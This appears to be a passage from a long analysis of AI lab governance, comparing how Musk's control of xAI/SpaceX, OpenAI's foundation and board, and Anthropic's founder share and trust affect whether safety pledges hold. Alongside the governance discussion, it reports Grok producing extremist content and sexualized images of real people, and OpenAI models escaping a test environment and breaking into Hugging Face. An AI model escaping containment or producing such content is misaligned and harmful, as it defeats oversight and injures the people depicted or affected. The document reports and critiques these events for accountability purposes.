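In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions. It promised to publish those instructions, review changes before they took effect, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

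These measures did not prevent a worse failure on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had been complaining publicly about Grok's answers, and had announced days earlier that it was much improved. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X. It launched Grok 4 the next day. It later apologized and blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

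The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X said it would stop all users from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

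CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy with restrictions on Grok before the scandal, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the preceding weeks. Mullick's *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (2026) reported that the engineer sued in June 2026. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with his companies, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). Courts have not settled these claims. But if staff did warn the company, the people they warned had no power to overrule Musk.

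### Imposing caution overnight

Musk's control would be valuable if he decided a model was too dangerous. He could stop its training or release the same day, and neither investors nor directors could reverse the decision.

Musk has used this kind of power at SpaceX, though not over AI. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Musk refused, saying the company would have become complicit in a major act of war and an escalation of the conflict. A Ukrainian presidential adviser said the decision had let Russian ships go on firing missiles at civilians. Investors had no say, and nobody else at the company was in a position to weigh whether refusing would prevent something terrible or cause it.

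The closest examples in AI are the restrictions xAI placed on Grok in July 2025 and January 2026. They show that xAI could act within hours or days, but both times it acted after the harm had begun, and in January governments were also threatening penalties. Neither restriction was a precaution that a more widely owned company would have found hard to take.

Musk's support for regulation is better evidence that his concern is sincere. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The bill would have covered xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Supporting a law for everyone puts a lab at much less of a disadvantage than holding back alone, because its competitors have to slow down too.

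Fear of AI can also make a controller hurry, because if he thinks powerful AI is coming anyway and trusts himself more than his competitors, he may conclude that the safest course is to build it first. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) reports that Musk argued in August 2026 that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore could make no sense of his reason. In the keep-or-break model, this belief raises both *M*, the value of keeping a pledge, and *B*, the private benefit of breaking it. Outsiders therefore learn little about what a controller will do from knowing that he fears AI.

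In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Musk was among the leaders who supported it. Later that month SpaceX released Grok 4.7 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The release did not contradict a call for everyone to slow down together, and the safety upgrades may have been real, but there is no public sign that SpaceX has delayed a model or reduced its training since then. In October its representatives testified about AI safety to New York's city council, after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena (CBS News, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*).

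A general slowdown could be expensive for SpaceX even if Grok lost no ground to its competitors, because the company also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* puts the contract at $1.25 billion a month. That would be $15 billion over a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Musk could give up some of the rent without asking anyone, and he would bear about 40% of the loss himself.

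## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control without majority ownership

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, and its other founders later refused him the kind of power he now has at SpaceX. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the founders had started it partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

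OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money for computers and staff. No founder received shares with extra votes, and investors could not elect directors. OpenAI therefore fits neither of the usual types. A few directors with no majority stake have formal control, but they depend on people who can withdraw their money, computers or labor.

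### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

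On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, as Gioino reports, and even Sutskever signed their letter. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the dismissal had put a planned sale of staff shares in doubt.

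Altman returned within days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following July.

According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That view is defensible, since the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. But the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and already had extensive rights to its technology, so they could have continued their work there without a nonprofit overseeing them. The directors already had all the votes they needed, so extra votes would not have helped them.

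Several of the people most worried about safety left OpenAI over the following year. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, each founded a new lab. Gioino notes that neither founder gave control of their lab to people charged with protecting its mission.

### A breakdown in trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm finished its review in March 2024 and found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to the published summary, the old board had acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Altman rejoined the board the same month.

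The episode is therefore poor evidence about what guardians would do if they thought a particular model was dangerous. But trust and safety are hard to separate completely. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by citing the review's conclusion. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a model from the company's managers, so if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, they cannot judge whether the company is keeping its safety pledges.

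### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI made a pledge that outsiders could in principle measure. It created a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded. By the company's later figures, its computing capacity grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. If "secured" meant roughly the capacity it was using in 2023, a fifth of that was about 2% of its capacity in 2025. The company would also spread that amount over four years.

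Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, based on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not told the team how it would calculate the figure.

Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, moving its work to other groups. Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, but their statement, reproduced in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, did not account for the 20%.

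OpenAI never published an account that would support its possible defenses, namely that it had until July 2027 to use the computing power and that other teams also did safety research. The pressure probably came from inside the company rather than from investors, as researchers and products such as ChatGPT competed for scarce chips. The board could have insisted on the allocation, but Sutskever had lost his seat in November, so none of the team's leaders was on the board when the shortage became serious.

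### What OpenAI may do if a competitor is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The framework has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that:

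- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this

This is more candid than an unconditional promise that a lab would drop under competition, and OpenAI would at least have to admit what it was doing. But if the competitor has almost no safeguards, the third condition requires very little. The first condition, like the word "uniquely" in Meta's framework, becomes easier to satisfy as competitors become more reckless. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

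In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it also says it expects to update the document before any model reaches that level. A harder test came in August 2026, when OpenAI said that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused part of its training and testing. By then it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

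OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for it, but OpenAI had not yet updated the framework. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards when it needed them.

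OpenAI thus kept the harder part of the promise, at least partly and for a few weeks, but did not have the rules ready, which was the easier part. Writing the rules in advance matters because a company that has just built a valuable model has a strong reason to decide that its existing precautions are enough.

Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, an article on a Russian technology site, that in August OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which was responsible for its safety framework, and divided the work among other units. In May it had published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework omits the promise to stop developing Critical models. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, but following the stricter one remains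 largely voluntary.

### The 2025 restructuring

The 2019 structure capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit anything above the cap. As OpenAI needed more money, the cap and the nonprofit's control made investors reluctant to provide it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. Some investors had made part of their funding depend on a restructuring, which put considerable pressure on OpenAI to complete one.

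OpenAI completed a revised version in October 2025. It removed the cap, turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the initial ownership:

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Power to appoint its directors |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | All of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
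| Staff and other investors | 47% | None |

The Foundation was not even the largest shareholder. It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint every director and remove any of them. Not For Private Gain's *November update* observes that the Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. That matters less than it might, because only the Foundation can appoint replacements.

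The Foundation's economic stake has probably shrunk since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of this money bought new shares, the stake would have fallen to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. If keeping a safety pledge cost the company $10 billion, the Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion that it could have spent on charitable work.

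The Foundation's stake in OpenAI makes it a less detached guardian than the directors of Ben & Jerry's. It plans to use the stake to pay for medical research and other causes, much as the foundations behind Hershey and Novo Nordisk use those companies' profits. Since the Foundation would lose money by blocking a profitable model, it has a reason to avoid pointless sacrifices, but the causes that money would fund also give it a respectable reason to approve the model.

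The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not objecting:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
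- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes similar commitments to Delaware's attorney general.

The first term is much stronger than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance competing interests. Outsiders still do not know how broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security", because it has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

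The memorandum is also an agreement with a public official, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. But it gives the attorney general three weeks' notice of a change of control, rather than the veto that British ministers had over The Times. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and an attorney general who objected would probably have to rely on general powers over charities.

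### The same people on two boards

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but nearly all of its directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The main exception at first was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, which seems a modest remedy for this overlap.

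Fried, the Harvard law professor who distrusts mission guardians, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that it was no more constrained than the 2023 board was. The first claim is too simple, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and is still a director. The second is right about investors, who cannot replace the Foundation's directors. But those directors all know that Altman was reinstated within days of his dismissal in 2023, and that most of the directors who voted for it left the board.

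According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten Foundation directors at the start of September 2026 had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. They are not obvious choices for a board that wanted more distance from the business, though their ties do not prove that they would put revenue first.

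The best evidence that the committee has real power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A week's delay to finish some tests would be useful, but it would be little evidence that the committee could stop a major product for a year.

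The committee's role in the summer's worst incident is unknown. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff for overseeing the company. The committee can halt a release, but that power may be of little use if a model does harm before anyone proposes to release it.

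In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and now advises the US government on testing AI. The Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second separate director that the memorandum required by late October. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

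If OpenAI wanted a compliant board, Christiano was an unusual choice. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He can understand technical evidence without relying on managers to interpret it, and people would notice if he resigned in protest. But he has only one vote, and after his appointment nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board.

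### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. He asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

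After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a competitor, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI kept its founding promises, and the court did not approve the 2025 structure as a good way to protect them.

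The time limit for suing makes it harder to enforce a pledge that weakens gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, and each change was easier to defend than all of them together. A plaintiff who sues early may have little harm to point to, but waiting for clearer evidence can mean missing the deadline. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the mission, since he owned a competing lab and stood to gain from trouble at OpenAI.

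### A stock listing and a promise about superintelligence

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. Public investors could not elect directors if the Class N shares kept their present rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the safety committee's contract, will remain in force after the listing.

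The terms might change before then. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Murdoch's company got its undertakings on The Times lifted in a similar way.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman made a new promise in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They added that if building superintelligence meant people losing control of their future, OpenAI would prefer not to build it.

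They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until a limit is set, nobody can tell whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge.

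OpenAI has given some evidence that it would accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. When an agent broke out of a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". It has not said how much the pause set it back. A temporary pause after an accident is also easier to defend to staff and investors than permanently declining to build a product that works.

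OpenAI made an earlier promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter is still on its website, as the memorandum requires, but OpenAI has said little about how it would keep this promise. Altman said in August that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI internally by the end of 2026. If he believes competitors are nearly as close, OpenAI should be able to say which of them would qualify for its help.

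The people who run the company wrote the November pledge and could revise it. The Foundation could make that harder by writing the pledge's limits into the company's governance guidelines, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval. However, most of the Foundation directors who would give that approval also sit on the company's board.

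## Anthropic: founders with a voting majority and a trust that picks most directors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 because they wanted a lab that gave safety more weight, and they ran Anthropic for more than five years without extra votes. Since the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven founders have jointly held a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no stake in the company, picks most of the directors. Zuckerberg and Musk can each choose the whole board that decides whether to keep a safety pledge, while Anthropic's founders can choose fewer than half of their company's directors.

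The listing closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion, including the proceeds of a simultaneous private sale. Investors in both sales got very little say in the company.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, describes five classes of stock:

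| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | A single share that elects most directors | No |
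| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers all matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders and the trust therefore elect the entire board between them, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. By contrast, public shareholders elect about 30% of the directors at The New York Times. Anthropic told buyers of its Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. New Class A shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1%, however many the company issues.

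Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but they have influence as lenders and suppliers. The contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A lab that held back a profitable model might miss such a target, no matter what special shares it had issued.

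### Seven founders and one vote

The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, often described as another co-founder, is not among them. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

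A majority of the founders, currently four of the seven, decides how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If no majority agrees, that share generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, if Class A holders split 60% to 40% on a merger, the founders' share would count as about 30.1% for and 20% against. The total would stay at 60% to 40%, so the other shareholders would in effect have decided. A tie is impossible when all seven founders vote yes or no, so the rule will matter more if someone abstains or if departures leave an even number.

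The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This event-based sunset is fairly generous, since it could be decades before five founders leave, and with three left, two people could cast a majority of the general vote. But unlike Musk's ten-vote shares, the share cannot be inherited by the founders' children.

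Each founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes. At that ratio, the seven founders together owned about 10% of the company before the sale of new stock. If keeping a safety pledge cost Anthropic $10 billion, together they would lose about $1 billion.

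That amount will probably shrink. Every founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would cut the group's loss to about $200 million. Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% and still have their say over the Class F share. They would then bear about $20 million of a $10 billion loss, and in the keep-or-break model, whether they kept a safety pledge would depend almost entirely on how much they valued it. Founders who care about the charities they have given stock to would still have a reason to want a high share price. Dario Amodei also keeps the votes of two charities' shares under irrevocable agreements.

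### The trust's slow start

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so they are the kind of self-appointed mission guardians that Fried and Reiter distrust. They receive a salary, reportedly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but no shares. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years.

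The trustees appointed their first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and their second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. Journalists in 2024 had expected them to gain the right to choose a majority by the end of that year. They got their majority only in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was within the original four years, but for most of that time Anthropic was citing a safeguard that was not yet fully working.

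That majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so by leaving the seat empty for more than four months, the trustees gave him the deciding vote when the board split evenly.

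The trust's other weakness was its kill switch, which Fried and Reiter favor. It let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic disclosed it from the start, describing it as a failsafe, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the company had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

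The threshold before the listing was reportedly 85%, so anyone who gathered more than 15% of the votes could have saved the trust. Even that threshold offers less protection when a decision by the trust threatens every investor's money, which is when the public would most need the trust to hold firm.

Anthropic asked people to rely on the trust for three years before it published the rules, so outsiders could not check the details. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus.

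### A dispute over a director

Suppose the trust decides that one of its directors has been too willing to approve risky models. It removes that director and elects a stricter one, whom the founders consider hostile to the company.

The founders cannstop this, because although their 50.1% counts in elections for the other seats, only the Class T share elects and removes the trust's directors. The founders could object in private or in public, but the trustees could ignore them. If the trust has filled all four of its seats on the seven-member board, its directors can outvote the rest. They could insist on keeping a safety pledge or approve its withdrawal. Because boards normally decide who is chief executive, they could also dismiss Dario Amodei, whereas SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk.

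If the founders fill one of the remaining three seats with someone the trustees think reckless, the trust cannot stop them either. The founders would win with 50.1% of the vote even if every other Class A holder sided with the trust. But the new director would still be in a minority on the board.

So the founders' voting majority matters less for day-to-day decisions about a pledge than its size suggests. It lets them block a takeover, or a change to the company's public purpose that investors might want. The directors make the final decisions about the pledge itself, and the trust picks most of them. The founders' practical influence comes from running the company. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both the trustees and the directors they choose also rely on managers for much of what they know about a new model.

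### Who could abolish the trust

Suppose next that the directors the trust picked delay a model worth tens of billions of dollars, and someone wants to abolish the trust.

Public investors could not abolish the trust alone. Even if every Class A holder outside the founders' group voted to abolish it, they would lose to the Class F share. This has changed since June, when Gioino wrote that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's mission.

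The founders' 50.1% would not be enough either. The charter that loops examined in October allowed the company to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholder agreed.

The other route bypasses the trustees. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI labs closely, read the whole prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On this reading, overriding the trust requires the consent of the Founder LLC, through its Class F share, and of the employees, through their Class E shares, and the power to do so has passed from investors to the people who work at Anthropic.

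Some accounts describe the trust as less vulnerable. Its defenders argued before the listing that nobody could take away its right to choose most directors without the trustees' approval. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share does not expire, and Popular AI presents the Class E vote as a safeguard for "specified protections", not as a way to weaken the trust. In the October charter, loops found nothing that let other shareholders overrule the trustees, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

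These accounts may be compatible, because the charter can protect the trust's share while a separate agreement allows others to change the trust that holds it. The Class E vote can also be both a safeguard and a threat, since it protects the trust only as long as the employees withhold their consent. Mowshowitz's reading seems more useful for judging a pledge because it covers the ways around the trust as well as its formal powers.

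Much then depends on what the employees would do. OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board in 2023, and many of them had a financial motive. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety, but many also own stock, and the founders decide who works there. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. An employee who resigns over a broken pledge and joins another lab therefore loses any formal say in Anthropic's future.

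The Class E vote may still be better than OpenAI's old arrangement. If employees can force out overseers anyway by threatening to leave, a vote at least has rules and gives the trustees time to make their case.

### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

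The promise began to weaken before 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would say so publicly and press the government for regulation. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

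Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, went much further. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved many of the stricter safeguards into the recommendations.

| | 2023 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop or delay | Whenever its safeguards fell short of what its policy required | If it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe significant |
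| What competitors were doing | Irrelevant, except in an extreme emergency | Central to the decision |
| Main way of holding the company to account | Fixed safeguards for each level of danger | Published safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review |

Anthropic mainly argued that stopping alone might make the world less safe. It wrote in the new policy that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful labs would lose the ability to do safety research. Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic also argued that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards without government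 help.

Some of this is persuasive. Protecting a model from a determined foreign intelligence service may well be beyond any private company. If crossing a threshold would force a ruinous pause, a lab has a strong reason to decide that its newest model falls just below it. A more flexible policy might make the lab more honest about the danger. The risk reports have given outsiders something to examine, and METR, an independent evaluator, did so in October.

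*Who Elected Anthropic*, a critical essay, replied that a promise does not bind a company that can always find a reason to escape it, and that Anthropic helps create the competitive conditions it now cites as its excuse. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change showed how poorly prepared society was for catastrophic risks from AI. He found the reasoning understandable, but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

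The critics are right that the new condition is very hard to fail. Anthropic would have to stop only if it believed both that it was ahead and that catastrophe was a significant risk, and it judges both questions itself. A lab in second place never has to stop, and the leader can usually find some measure on which a competitor is close behind.

Under the policy, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust. The board had six members in February. The trust had chosen three of them, if loops is right to count Chris Liddell, who joined that month. No director or trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trustees' right to be consulted was much weaker than the veto that the national directors of The Times used against Murdoch's company.

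No investor is known to have demanded the change, although Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic made the change mostly because of competition and because its founders had reassessed what a pause would achieve. It is not known to have paused a model under the old promise, so it gave up the promise without finding out how much keeping it would hurt the company.

### The limits on military use

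The second pledge came under pressure in the same week. Anthropic was one of the labs that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, and the military was using its model, Claude, on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

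On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its new safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept. Hegseth threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use a Cold War law to compel its cooperation. Amodei refused on Thursday, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens.

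The government retaliated the next day. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth eventually sanctioned Anthropic under two laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

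Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the measures later that month, and on 27 August ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But Anthropic had challenged the use of the second law separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the sanction. The California ruling also could not make the Pentagon buy Claude again, and by then the Pentagon had lined up Google and others for its classified networks.

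Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's response to the refusal might reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because other customers might leave to protect their own government business. Some investors urged the company to calm the dispute, Reuters reported, but Anthropic kept both limits.

The eventual cost seems to have been much smaller. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store within days, and Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 reached $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Most of that growth had nothing to do with the Pentagon. But nobody could be sure in February that customers would stay, so the refusal is still good evidence that Amodei was willing to lose money to keep this pledge.

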